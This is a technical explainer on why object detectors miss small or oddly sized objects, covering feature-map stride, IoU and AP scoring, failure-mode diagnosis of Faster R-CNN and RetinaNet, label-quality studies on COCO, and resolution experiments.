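# Why object detectors miss objects of unusual size: the explanations and the experiments that test them

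## How object detectors work and what "size" means in an image

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding and naming the objects in an image. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, a survey by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), defines it as determining whether an image contains instances of predefined categories, such as people, cars or dogs, and returning the position and extent of each one. A bounding box, an upright rectangle that fits tightly around the object, usually gives the position and extent. An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of these boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and robots depend on object detectors.

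Before 2012, detectors relied on visual features that engineers designed by hand. That year AlexNet, a deep neural network, set a record in image classification, and detection research moved to networks that learn their features from labelled images. Researchers train most detectors on COCO, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes, and also use it to score them.

A missed object, or false negative, is one that is present and labelled but that no correct detection matches. Size is a common factor in such misses. Liu and colleagues list two separate reasons why objects of one class differ in size in images. The objects themselves vary, as chairs do, and the camera may be near or far. An object may therefore cover very few pixels or appear at a size that is rare in the training images. In edited or unusual pictures, an object's size may also not fit the scene, as when a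 parked car is no bigger than the shoes beside it.

### From pixels to boxes

The image enters the detector as a grid of pixels, often resized to 640 × 640. The backbone, usually the largest part of the network, turns these pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what each region of the image contains. Engineers rarely train a backbone from scratch. For example, the fast detector RF-DETR (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, *RF-DETR*, 2025) starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network already trained on a very large collection of images.

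The backbone's output is a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds the features of one patch of the image. The map's stride is the number of input pixels between neighbouring cells. Some backbones keep one stride throughout. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stride of 16 in all twelve blocks of its backbone, so a 640 × 640 image becomes a grid of 40 × 40 cells. Older convolutional backbones shrink the map in stages. The backbone in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (2016) produces maps with strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32.

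Stride matters a great deal for a small object. Take one that is 16 pixels wide and 16 high:

| Stride | Cells in a 640 × 640 image | Cells the 16-pixel object covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 16 (4 × 4) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 4 (2 × 2) |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 32 | 400 | a quarter of one |

These counts assume that the object lines up with the grid. On the map of stride 32, it then fills a quarter of one cell's patch, and background fills the rest. If it lies across a corner where cells meet, four cells each hold a fragment. The map still registers the object, because a cell's features draw on an area wider than the stride, but one list of numbers represents both the object and its surroundings, and the map cannot record its outline. On the map of stride 4, the same object covers sixteen cells, as many as an object of 128 pixels would cover on the map of stride 32.

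Fine maps are the natural place to look for small objects, and coarse maps for large ones, but the fine maps come from early in the backbone, where features describe edges and textures and carry little information about an object's class. The standard remedy is a feature pyramid, which enlarges the coarse, late maps and adds them to the finer, early ones level by level, so that every map carries both kinds of information. Fine maps take a lot of memory and computation, however. The original feature pyramid left out the backbone's first stage because of the memory it would take, and many fast detectors begin at stride 8, where the 16-pixel object covers four cells.

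Designs differ in the next step, picking out candidate regions. Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector, places preset boxes of several sizes and shapes, called anchors, at every cell. A small network scores each anchor as object or background and passes the best ones on as proposals, which a second stage classifies and adjusts. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly at every cell. YOLO26, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), has maps of stride 8, 16 and 32, which together give 8,400 predictions for a 640 × 640 image.

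The third design, introduced in 2020 with a detector named DETR, replaces anchors with object queries. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) describes these as a small set of learned vectors that enter a transformer decoder together, extract information about objects from the image features and yield one prediction each. Current detectors of this type often use 300 queries.

Whatever its design, a detector gives each candidate a score for every class and four numbers that set the position, width and height of its box. To learn these outputs, it needs a rule for matching candidates to labelled objects. Faster R-CNN's proposal network matches them by overlap. An anchor counts as an object if its overlap with a labelled box is above 0.7 (on a measure defined below), and as background if its overlap with every labelled box is below 0.3. Training mostly ignores the anchors in between. Size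 already matters at this stage, because an object that no anchor overlaps well gives the network little to learn from.

Several neighbouring candidates usually cover the same object, so most detectors finish by removing duplicates. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. DETR and its successors skip this step. Their training pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction, and the network learns to give the others low scores. YOLO26 can run with or without suppression, and its accuracy is 0.6 to 0.8 points lower without it.

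The boxes a detector displays also depend on a confidence threshold that the user chooses. An object whose best box scores 0.2 is missed at a threshold of 0.25 but found at 0.15.

### How researchers score a detector

A predicted box almost never matches the labelled box exactly, so the standard way to score it is by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled object is at least 0.5. Each labelled object can match only one detection, and duplicates count as errors.

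Average precision (AP) turns these matches into a score. Suppose the test images contain four labelled dogs, and the detector returns five boxes with the name "dog". From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of the four dogs found so far. The first two boxes raise recall to 0.25 and then 0.5, with precision at 1. The fourth box raises recall to 0.75, with precision at 0.75. Recall goes no higher because the detector missed the fourth dog. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here about 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.69.

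The COCO score averages this over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Researchers multiply it by 100 and call it AP or mAP (mean AP). It is now widely used on other datasets too, such as *WildFin* (2026), a dataset of fish filmed in the wild. Researchers also compute AP separately by object size. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) gives the usual limits: small objects have an area under 32 × 32 pixels, medium objects are between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96, and large objects are above 96 × 96.

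IoU is harder on small boxes than it looks. Move a 10 × 10 box by 2 pixels to the right and 2 pixels down. It now shares 8 × 8 = 64 pixels with its old position, the two together cover 136, and the IoU is 0.47, which fails the test. Move a 100 × 100 box by the same amount and the IoU is 0.92. For a square box of side *s* that shifts by *d* pixels in both directions,

IoU = (*s* − *d*)² / (2*s*² − (*s* − *d*)²).

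At a threshold of 0.5, the formula allows a shift of about 18 per cent of the side, or 1.8 pixels for the small box and 18 for the large one. At 0.95 it allows 1.3 per cent, or about an eighth of a pixel for the small box. The COCO average includes the 0.95 threshold, so a perfect score on small objects would require errors well below one pixel.

*A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to a 6 × 6 box. A diagonal shift of one pixel lowers its IoU to 0.53, and a shift of four pixels lowers it to 0.06. The same shifts lower the IoU of a 36 × 36 box only to 0.90 and 0.65. IoU depends only on the ratio of *d* to *s*, so it would treat all sizes alike if a detector's errors shrank in proportion to the object. Errors do not shrink this way, because pixels are discrete and neither a network nor a human labeller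 can place the edge of a blurred, ten-pixel object to within a fraction of a pixel.

The strongest recent detectors are still much more accurate on some object sizes than on others. The figures below are for COCO's validation images and come from Robinson and colleagues (first row), Feng and colleagues (second row), and Jocher and colleagues (third row, with non-maximum suppression).

| Detector | AP, all objects | Small | Medium | Large |
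|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR 2XL | 60.1 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 |
| GTR-X | 59.4 | 42.1 | 64.6 | 76.4 |
| YOLO26x | 57.5 | 41.8 | 62.1 | 73.3 |

All three networks score 31 to 35 points lower on small objects than on large ones, although their designs differ considerably. Changes to a detector's design or training can widen or narrow this gap. In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an existing detector around a stronger pretrained backbone. In the largest version, AP rose by 1.7 points on large objects and 1.5 on medium ones, but by only 0.4 on small ones. They conclude that the new backbone captures the overall meaning of an image well but fine detail poorly. Small objects gained most when Feng and colleagues first trained their detector on Objects365, another dataset of labelled photographs. Their largest GTR model gained 4.8 points on small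 objects, 2.8 on medium ones and 1.5 on large ones.

Neither comparison isolates a cause. Huang and colleagues also changed the decoder and the way they augment training images, and Objects365 adds new scenes and new examples of every size at once. AP itself is a blunt instrument for the purpose, too. A low score on small objects mixes missed objects with loose boxes, wrong names and false alarms, and only the first of these is a miss in the ordinary sense. (A loose box does become a miss under the formal definition, if it fails the IoU test and no other box passes.)

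### Three meanings of size

"Small" can mean at least three things, and much confusion in the literature comes from running them together.

An object's pixel size is the number of pixels it covers in the image given to the network. Pixel size limits how much detail the network receives about the object and, together with the stride, determines how many cells the object fills.

An object's relative size is the share of the image it occupies. Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Small Object Detection* and found that some studies follow COCO's limit of 32 × 32 pixels, while others call an object small if it occupies less than 1 per cent of the image. These definitions can classify the same object differently. In a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, 1 per cent is a square about 55 pixels wide, so an object of 50 × 50 is small by its share and medium by COCO's limits.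 In a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, 1 per cent is a square nearly 350 pixels wide, so an object can be small by its share and still contain plenty of detail. The meaning of "tiny" also varies. Some studies in the survey use it for objects of up to 4,500 square pixels, more than four times COCO's limit for "small", whereas Wang and colleagues use it only for objects under 16 × 16.

Size relative to the scene means whether an object is as big as it should be compared with the other things shown. This depends on the object's distance as well as its size in pixels. A car that covers fewer pixels than a pedestrian is normal if it is far down the street, but too small if it is right next to the pedestrian. COCO's size classes do not record this property, and it varies little in ordinary photographs because real objects mostly have the sizes we expect.

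The AP figures above use COCO's size classes, which are based on the original photograph, but the detector may receive a larger or smaller copy. An engineer can therefore raise the pixel size of every "small" object by feeding in a bigger copy. Robinson and colleagues did the reverse in one step of their tests, reducing the input from 640 to 576 pixels a side. AP fell by 1.1 points on small objects, 0.6 on medium ones and 0.1 on large ones. Every object kept its share of the image and its place in the scene, so pixel size (with the number of cells that follows from it) must account for the difference.

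Context is everything in the image outside the object, meaning the background, the other objects and their arrangement. *Context in object detection*, a review by Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), shows why context is useful with the example of a blurred keyboard, which is hard to identify on its own but easy to identify on a desk in front of a monitor. An experiment can change the context without changing the object's size, or change the size with little effect on the context. The table shows what the four common manipulations do.

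| Manipulation | Pixel size | Share of the image | Size relative to the scene | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing the whole image | changes | same | same | same content, more or fewer pixels |
| Cropping round the object and enlarging the crop | grows | grows | same, for whatever remains in view | partly lost |
| Resizing one object in place | changes | changes | changes | almost the same |
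| Swapping the background | same | same | may change | changes |

No single manipulation in the table changes only an object's size relative to the scene. Resizing one object comes closest, but it also changes the object's size in pixels, so a detector that fails on the result may be reacting to either change. Combining two manipulations partly solves this problem. If a mug is enlarged from 40 to 80 pixels and the whole picture is then shrunk to half its width and height, the mug is back at 40 pixels but is twice as large relative to the kitchen as it was originally. However, the kitchen has lost half its resolution in each direction, and the mug takes up four times its former share of the image.

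Editing also leaves traces in the image. Enlarging an object creates new pixels by interpolation, which adds no detail, so the object is blurrier than one photographed from close by. Shrinking an object uncovers a strip of background that the experimenter has to fill in. Pasting an object into another photograph can leave a visible edge or mismatched lighting. A fair experiment needs a control for these effects, such as an object that the experimenter cuts out and pastes back at its original size.

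### Five candidate explanations

Several explanations of why detectors miss objects are consistent with the accuracy gap between small and large objects in COCO, but they predict different results for cases that COCO rarely contains.

The simplest explanation is lost detail. A small object may not have enough pixels to show what it is, and the network loses more detail as its feature maps get coarser. Nikouei and colleagues identify this downsampling as a source of error because it removes the textures and edges that distinguish one class from another. If lost detail were the only cause, small objects would be hard to detect, but large, sharp ones would be easy, however odd they looked in their surroundings. A large object that had been shrunk and then enlarged would also be hard to detect, because enlarging it does not restore the lost detail.

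One explanation is that the network's structure doesn't help it recognize the same object at different sizes. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so what it learns about a cat on the left of the picture largely carries over to a cat on the right. It has no comparable way to carry over what it learns about a 50-pixel cat to a 300-pixel cat. The network therefore lacks scale invariance, the property that its output stays the same when the object is resized. If this explanation is right, the network should fail at any size it did not train on, large or small, even in sharp images.

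The history of DETR shows that a detector's structure can affect how well it handles objects of different sizes, even when the benchmark stays the same. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR and reported clearly better results than Faster R-CNN on large objects, but named small objects as a weakness. *Deformable DETR* (2020) improved on small objects in particular, with a design that uses feature maps of several resolutions and needs a tenth as many training epochs (passes through the training data). However, COCO contains many objects of the sizes tested in both papers, so the results do not show what happens at a size that is absent from training.

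The third possible explanation is the mix of object sizes in the training data. If it is right, a detector should perform well at sizes that are common in that data and badly at sizes that are rare. Object sizes differ widely between datasets, so a detector trained on one and used on another has to handle a very different range. Wang and colleagues report a mean object size of about 157 pixels for PASCAL VOC (an older photograph collection), 99.5 for COCO and 12.8 for AI-TOD (a set of aerial images).

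This explanation overlaps with the one from network structure, since rare sizes would not be a problem for a network with perfect scale invariance. But the two predict different remedies. If rarity is the main problem, adding examples of the missing sizes should fix it without changing the network. If structure is the main problem, a different network should do better on the same data, and some failures should persist no matter how many training examples are added. One possible case is an object that falls between the cells of the finest map.

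Training photographs nearly always show objects at plausible sizes in plausible places. According to the context explanation, a detector can learn to use this regularity, which usually helps it. But it should then miss an object whose size is wrong for the scene, even if the object is sharp and has a common pixel size. It should find the same object again on a plain background, or after a crop that removes whatever makes the size look wrong. Jamali and colleagues argue that the wider scene is especially useful for detecting very small objects, because their own pixels and immediate surroundings provide little information. If so, swapping the background should also reduce detection of small objects more than detection of large ones.

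Part of the gap between sizes may come from how detections are scored rather than from a failure to find objects. A box two pixels off a ten-pixel object gets no credit at the usual threshold, though most people would say the detector had found the object. Missing labels have a similar effect, because a correct detection of an unlabelled object counts as a false alarm. Jocher and colleagues noticed many unlabelled objects in the training data for the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, a detector that looks for whatever class a text prompt names. They used an earlier model to add missing labels, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Those labels were missing from training data, but the same flaw in a test set would lower the scores of detectors that were right. If measurement explains part of the gap, the gap should narrow under a looser matching rule or with more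 complete labels.

The effect of IoU on scoring cannot be entirely separated from the other explanations, because IoU also helps to choose the examples a detector learns from. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a more forgiving measure for choosing examples only, leaving duplicate removal and the training loss unchanged. The AP of Faster R-CNN on AI-TOD rose from 11.1 to 16.1, so strict matching had been making the detector itself worse as well as lowering its score.

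## Where inside the detector a missed object is lost

A detector processes an image in stages and can lose an object at any of them. It may never propose a candidate box for the object, or it may propose a good box but give it a score too low to count. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) introduces a procedure that traces each missed object to the component that lost it, using the boxes and scores the detector computes along the way as well as its final output.

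### Five ways to lose an object

The procedure covers one-stage and two-stage detectors that start from anchors. The earliest failure is that no proposal fits the object. Faster R-CNN passes on only 1,000 proposals for a 640 × 480 image, so an object gets no fitting proposal if no anchor fits it well or if the proposal network scores the fitting anchors too low. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, treats all 163,206 of its anchors for an image of that size as proposals, so an object seldom lacks one that fits.

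The next component, the regressor, adjusts each proposal to fit the object more tightly, but it can also move a good box off the object. The classifier may give a well-placed box a high score for the wrong class, or a low score for every class, which marks it as background. Lastly, non-maximum suppression may delete a well-placed box with the right class in favour of a worse box with a higher score. Miller and colleagues attribute this error to the classifier too, because it gave the better box the lower score.

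Their algorithm counts a box as fitting if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, and it counts a class score if the score is at least 0.3. In an invented example, Faster R-CNN misses a cup 24 pixels wide and 24 high. Only two proposals come near the cup, and all the boxes are squares centred on it, so the IoU of any two boxes is the smaller area divided by the larger.

| Box | Width as proposal | IoU with cup | Width after adjustment | IoU with cup | Score for "cup" | Best other score |
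|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 0.56 | 28 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.05 (bowl) |
| B | 40 | 0.36 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.04 (bowl) |

The algorithm begins with the adjusted boxes. Box A fits, so the regressor and the proposals are in the clear. A's score for "cup" is below 0.3, so suppression did not remove a correct detection. No other class reaches 0.3 either, which leaves confusion with background as the verdict. Box B has a higher score for "cup", but this makes no difference because B does not fit. Small changes to the numbers lead to the other four verdicts:

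| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scores 0.45 for "bowl" | Confusion with another class | A fits, but only a wrong class reaches 0.3 |
| A scores 0.45 for "cup" and B scores 0.60 | Suppression by a worse box | A and B have an IoU of 0.60, so suppression deletes A and keeps B, which does not fit the cup |
| The regressor widens A to 35 pixels | Bad box adjustment | A's IoU drops from 0.56 to 0.47 |
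| A is 36 pixels wide as a proposal and 35 after adjustment | No proposal | No box reaches 0.5 before or after adjustment |

The background category contains the misses that fit no other category. A box that scores 0.28 for "cup" and 0.27 for "bowl" falls into it, although the classifier clearly responded to an object. The verdicts also depend on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, both boxes in the first table would count as detections of a cup, B would suppress A, and the miss would move from background to suppression.

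### What happened to the missed objects

Miller and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, each with a standard ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. In a follow-up, *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues tested both detectors on five datasets, using only classes that also occur in COCO. The five include ExDark, which contains photographs taken in low light, COD10K, which shows camouflaged animals and people, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places.

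| Dataset | Labelled objects | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,335 | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 40,138 | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| ExDark | 23,710 | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| COD10K | 1,124 | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| ObjectNet | 2,777 | 52.7% | 45.4% |

These rates don't isolate the effect of size. Objects in Pascal VOC are larger on average than those in COCO, which probably makes them easier to detect, but the VOC test also has 20 classes instead of 80. ObjectNet has the highest miss rates even though each of its images shows one object prominently, so detectors can evidently miss large objects when the viewpoint or setting is unusual.

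The original study gives the share of misses on COCO that falls under each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Bad box adjustment | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Confusion with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Confusion with background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Suppression by a worse box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

For most missed objects, the detector had a box that fitted, but the classifier treated it as background. This was the most common mechanism on every dataset in the follow-up except ObjectNet. In Faster R-CNN, the proposal network had already marked these regions as likely objects, so the objects were lost at classification. The classifier's three kinds of failure together account for 77.5 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO and 94 per cent of RetinaNet's.

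RetinaNet rarely lacks a proposal for an object, yet it misses more of COCO's objects than Faster R-CNN does. Because an object with a proposal can still be lost at a later stage, better proposals could recover at most the 20 per cent in the first row for Faster R-CNN, and probably less. The largest backbone that Miller and colleagues tried lowered RetinaNet's miss rate on COCO only from 32.7 to 30.8 per cent and left the share of background confusions at 78 per cent.

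An object's size affects where the detector loses it. On nearly all of the five datasets, the objects that got no proposal or a badly adjusted box were mostly small, while those that the classifier confused with another class tended to be larger. Miller and colleagues suggest that the proposal network has trouble telling small objects from background, or that no anchor is small enough for them. If the smallest anchor is 32 pixels wide, for example, a 20-pixel square object inside it has an IoU of only 0.39. They hypothesize that the classifier confuses large objects because their boxes also contain other objects. The box around a table, for example, usually includes chairs and bowls, so its features match several classes.

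The second pattern may have a simpler explanation. The algorithm records a confusion with another class whenever any fitting box has a high score for a wrong class. If a box that correctly detects a large chair also overlaps the missed table by half, the algorithm counts the table as confused with a chair, even if the classifier made no such mistake. This is much less likely to happen to a small, isolated object.

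The evidence on size consists of box plots, without numerical values, showing the sizes of the objects missed through each mechanism. The plots do not show what share of missed small objects had no proposal. Confusion with background accounts for most misses overall, so it may well account for most missed small objects too.

### Diagnosis from the output alone

Older tools use only a detector's final boxes and the labels. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) examined two detectors with hand-designed features on Pascal VOC. It sorted false alarms by cause: a loose or duplicate box, or confusion with a similar class, a dissimilar class or background. For misses, it instead examined which properties made an object hard to detect, such as its size, viewpoint and how much of it was hidden.

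Both detectors missed 30 to 40 per cent of the objects, even at a very low confidence threshold. Size was the best single predictor of a miss. When Hoiem and colleagues ranked objects by size within each class, the detectors had missed nearly all of the smallest tenth. The smallest 30 per cent made up about half of all misses. But size accounted for only 20 per cent of the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about whether a given object will be found. The rest depended on other factors, including odd viewpoints and unusual appearance.

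The very largest objects were often hard to detect as well. For aeroplanes, one detector's score (average precision, adjusted so that groups of different sizes are comparable) rose from 0.02 in the smallest tenth to 0.76 for large ones, then fell to 0.35 in the largest tenth. Very large objects in photographs often extend beyond the edge of the picture or appear from an unusual angle, so an experiment that only enlarges an object would not reproduce these difficulties.

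Many of the missed objects had a predicted box that overlapped them, but too little to count as a detection. When Hoiem and colleagues lowered the required overlap to 10 per cent, the number of missed objects fell by 40 to 85 per cent, depending on the class and the detector.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts false alarms and misses into six types of error. A detection can have the wrong class, a loose box (an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5), or both. It can also duplicate a better detection, or lie on background, with an IoU of at most 0.1 with every labelled object. The sixth type is a missed object that isn't already covered by a wrong-class or loose-box error. To measure the effect of each type, TIDE corrects only the errors of that type and calculates how much AP rises.

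Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, had an AP of 61.7 on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Correcting the missed objects would add 7.0 points, the loose boxes 6.2, false alarms on background 4.1 and wrong classes 3.3. At a threshold of 0.9, AP was 12.0, and correcting loose boxes alone would add 55.1 points. The COCO score includes thresholds this strict, so it depends on how tightly boxes fit far more than a count of misses does.

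The regressor is usually not at fault when TIDE reports a loose-box error. Miller and colleagues applied both schemes to the same missed objects in COCO. TIDE attributed about 40 per cent of the misses to loose boxes, with or without a wrong class, while the other scheme traced only 2.5 per cent to the regressor for Faster R-CNN and 0.1 per cent for RetinaNet.

The invented cup shows how this can happen. In the suppression case, the detector displays only box B, with an IoU of 0.44, and TIDE records a loose box. The detector had also computed box A, which fitted well, but suppressed it because the classifier scored B higher. The same output can arise without suppression. If B scores 0.40 for "cup" and A stays at 0.12, A falls below the confidence threshold and only B appears. The regressor produced a well-fitting box in both cases, so an engineer who tried to improve it because of TIDE's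 result would be working on the wrong component.

TIDE is still useful for comparing detectors with different inner workings. One detector it has been used to test, FCOS, has no anchors and predicts a box directly at each location. FCOS was among the detectors that lost the least accuracy to missed objects, and Bolya and colleagues suggest that a detector with anchors is likely to miss an object that none of its anchors fits. This agrees with the pattern for small objects without proposals, although FCOS differs from the other detectors in more than its lack of anchors.

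### Naming objects whose position is given

Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, measured how well a classifier can do when it doesn't have to find the objects. Borji trained a network to name the contents of COCO's labelled boxes, each resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and gave it the true boxes at test time. Borji then scored its answers as if they came from a detector, using the network's confidence as the detection score. Because every box is perfect, AP is the same at any IoU threshold, and every lost point comes from errors in naming.

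The AP was 78.2, which Borji treats as an empirical upper bound for detectors. The table breaks this score down by object size, alongside the scores for FCOS from Borji's tests and for RF-DETR 2XL, the strongest detector in the earlier comparison.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes, named by a classifier | 63.5 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| FCOS | 26.5 | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| RF-DETR 2XL | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 |

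Even with perfect boxes, small objects score 21 AP points lower than large ones. The difference is 28 points for FCOS and 33 for RF-DETR. AP is not additive, so subtracting these figures does not show exactly how much of the gap comes from errors in locating objects, but a considerable part evidently remains when the boxes are perfect. This fits the lost-detail explanation, because the classifier received small objects enlarged to the same size as all the others and still identified them less accurately.

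RF-DETR is now within 8 points of the bound on large objects but 20 points short of it on small ones. Errors in locating objects account for only part of that shortfall. Borji's classifier is given only boxes that contain objects, so it also never has to reject background, the step where Miller and colleagues found most losses. The test therefore removes two difficulties at once, and its results don't show how much each contributes to the shortfall.

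The figure is also not a strict upper bound. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) object in *Label Convergence* that it depends on one trained network and ignores localisation. A better classifier would raise it, and detectors already exceed it on three COCO classes (snowboards, toothbrushes and toasters). Bolya and colleagues add that such bounds do not seem to account for wrong labels.

The TIDE paper also criticises Borji's method of ranking error types, which corrects one type after another until AP reaches 100. The credit each type gets depends on the order. Removing false alarms raises precision more when few others remain, so the types corrected late look more important than they are. TIDE avoids this by starting from the detector's original output for each type.

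### How much of the gap comes from the labels

All these diagnoses assume that the labels are correct. A badly drawn label can turn a good detection into a miss by lowering the IoU below the threshold. A missing label can hide a real miss, because an object the detector overlooks counts as a miss only if it is labelled.

Both kinds are common in COCO. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had its 5,000 validation images relabelled. Annotators marked every possible object with a point and drew a box for each point, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. The number of labelled objects rose by 40 per cent, from 36,781 to 51,487. Compared with the new labels, the old ones lacked 16,219 objects and had 7,736 badly placed boxes, but only 254 wrong classes. Wrong classes are too rare to explain why Borji's classifier did so much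 worse on small objects.

Most of the errors concerned small or doubtful objects. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was nearly undisputed, the number of missing objects fell to 2,685 and the number of badly placed boxes to 3,497. They tightened both conditions together, so the figures do not show the effect of size alone. The 40 per cent increase also overstates the effect on scores, because it includes members of crowds. COCO lets annotators draw one large box around a crowd, and Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani point out in *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection* (2024) that the official scoring leaves these regions out.

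When Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) redrew the outlines of COCO's objects more precisely in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, the average AP of four strong detectors that predict outlines rose from 49.6 to 57.3. Nearly all of the gain came at strict IoU thresholds, and scores at 0.5 hardly changed. Miller and colleagues used 0.5, so rough labels probably account for few of the misses they counted. However, Singh and colleagues scored outlines instead of boxes and did not report this result by object size.

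Singh and colleagues then added about 4,400 objects that COCO's annotators had left out, and AP fell to 55.6. They attributed the drop to the larger test set, since AP tends to be higher on smaller test sets. But AP would also be expected to fall if the detectors had missed many of the same objects as the annotators.

The most direct evidence on size comes from *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023), in which Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues had all of COCO relabelled, then trained and tested Faster R-CNN on the old and new labels. The last two rows of the table show how one set of human labels scores against the other when used in place of a detector's predictions.

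| Comparison | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, old labels | 24.3 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, new labels | 25.7 | 44.8 | 54.5 |
| Old labels scored against new | 33.0 | 51.5 | 65.4 |
| New labels scored against old | 35.6 | 52.2 | 63.6 |

Faster R-CNN did slightly better at every size with the new labels, but the gap between small and large objects was 28.8 points, compared with 27.7 with the old labels. If careless labelling were the main cause of the gap, careful relabelling should have reduced it.

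The last two rows support measurement as an explanation more strongly. Agreement between two sets of human labels is 28 to 32 points lower on small objects than on large ones, about the same as the detector's gap. Labeling rules account for some of this. Zimmermann and colleagues told annotators to ignore objects under 10 × 10 pixels, and some annotators deleted existing labels of that size while others kept them. The annotators also split up many crowds. In addition, human labels have no confidence scores, so doubtful labels cannot be ranked last when AP is calculated, as a detector's doubtful predictions are.

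Detectors can also exceed the level of agreement between human annotators. RF-DETR scores 43.2 on small objects, well above the 33 to 36 points in the table. Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that some detectors already scored higher than one set of human labels did against another, and they think detectors probably learn the habits of the annotators whose labels they train on. A high score may then partly reflect how well a detector predicts which small objects COCO's annotators chose to label.

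Hosoya and colleagues had one of their team carefully label 500 COCO images, then scored the labels as if they came from a detector. The labeller did better than EfficientDet-D7, a strong detector of the time, on medium and large objects, but not on small ones. This is weak evidence because there was only one labeller, and they call it circumstantial. It suggests that some of the small objects in COCO are at the limit of what a person can identify, so a detector could match those labels reliably only by learning the annotators' habits.

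### From where to why

The mechanisms show which component lost an object, but not why. Suppose a box fits a small cup well, but the classifier gives it a score of 0.12. The box may contain too few pixels to show a handle, the training images may have included few cups of that size, or the surroundings may be unusual for a cup. The miss would be classified as confusion with background whether the cause was lost detail, training sizes or context.

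Miller and colleagues' algorithm never attributes a miss to the backbone, because the backbone does not itself locate or classify objects. If the backbone discards the detail that distinguishes a cup from a doorknob, the algorithm attributes the miss to the classifier. Even a missing proposal does not prove that the anchors were too large, because candidate boxes can also disappear when only the context changes. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one of them and check whether the detector then finds the object.

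It is also unclear how far the method applies to newer designs, and Miller and colleagues leave detectors without anchors to future work. For FCOS, one such detector, the method would need only a small change. FCOS predicts each box in one step, so a missing proposal and a bad adjustment become the same failure. It still ends with non-maximum suppression, and the other checks work as before.

It is harder to determine where DETR loses an object, because DETR has neither anchors nor suppression. An engineer could still check whether any of its boxes fits a missed object and which scores that box received, but a low score would be ambiguous. DETR learns to give duplicates low scores, so a good box may score low because the network treats it as background or as a duplicate of a worse box. Faster R-CNN handles these two cases with separate mechanisms, so the algorithm can distinguish them.

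DETR may not lose an object at any single point. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructs images from DETR's features at successive stages. In its examples, a bicycle and several potted plants that DETR failed to detect fade gradually from one stage to the next, while false alarms often look more and more like a typical object of the wrong class. An analysis of 200 randomly chosen errors supports both trends. The study does not sort these errors by object size, so it does not show whether small objects fade earlier than large ones.

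## Training and testing at different resolutions

Resizing a whole image changes the pixel size of its objects without disturbing their context. In *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, Singh and Davis (2017) varied the resolution of training and test images separately to test whether networks fail on small objects because detail is missing or because the networks learned from objects of other sizes.

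### The size gap between ImageNet and COCO

At the time of Singh and Davis's study, most backbones were first trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one class name each. A backbone trained this way then has to work on the much smaller objects in COCO. Singh and Davis measured the length of objects relative to the image and found a median of 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO. The typical object therefore fills about 31 per cent of the picture in ImageNet and about 1 per cent in COCO.

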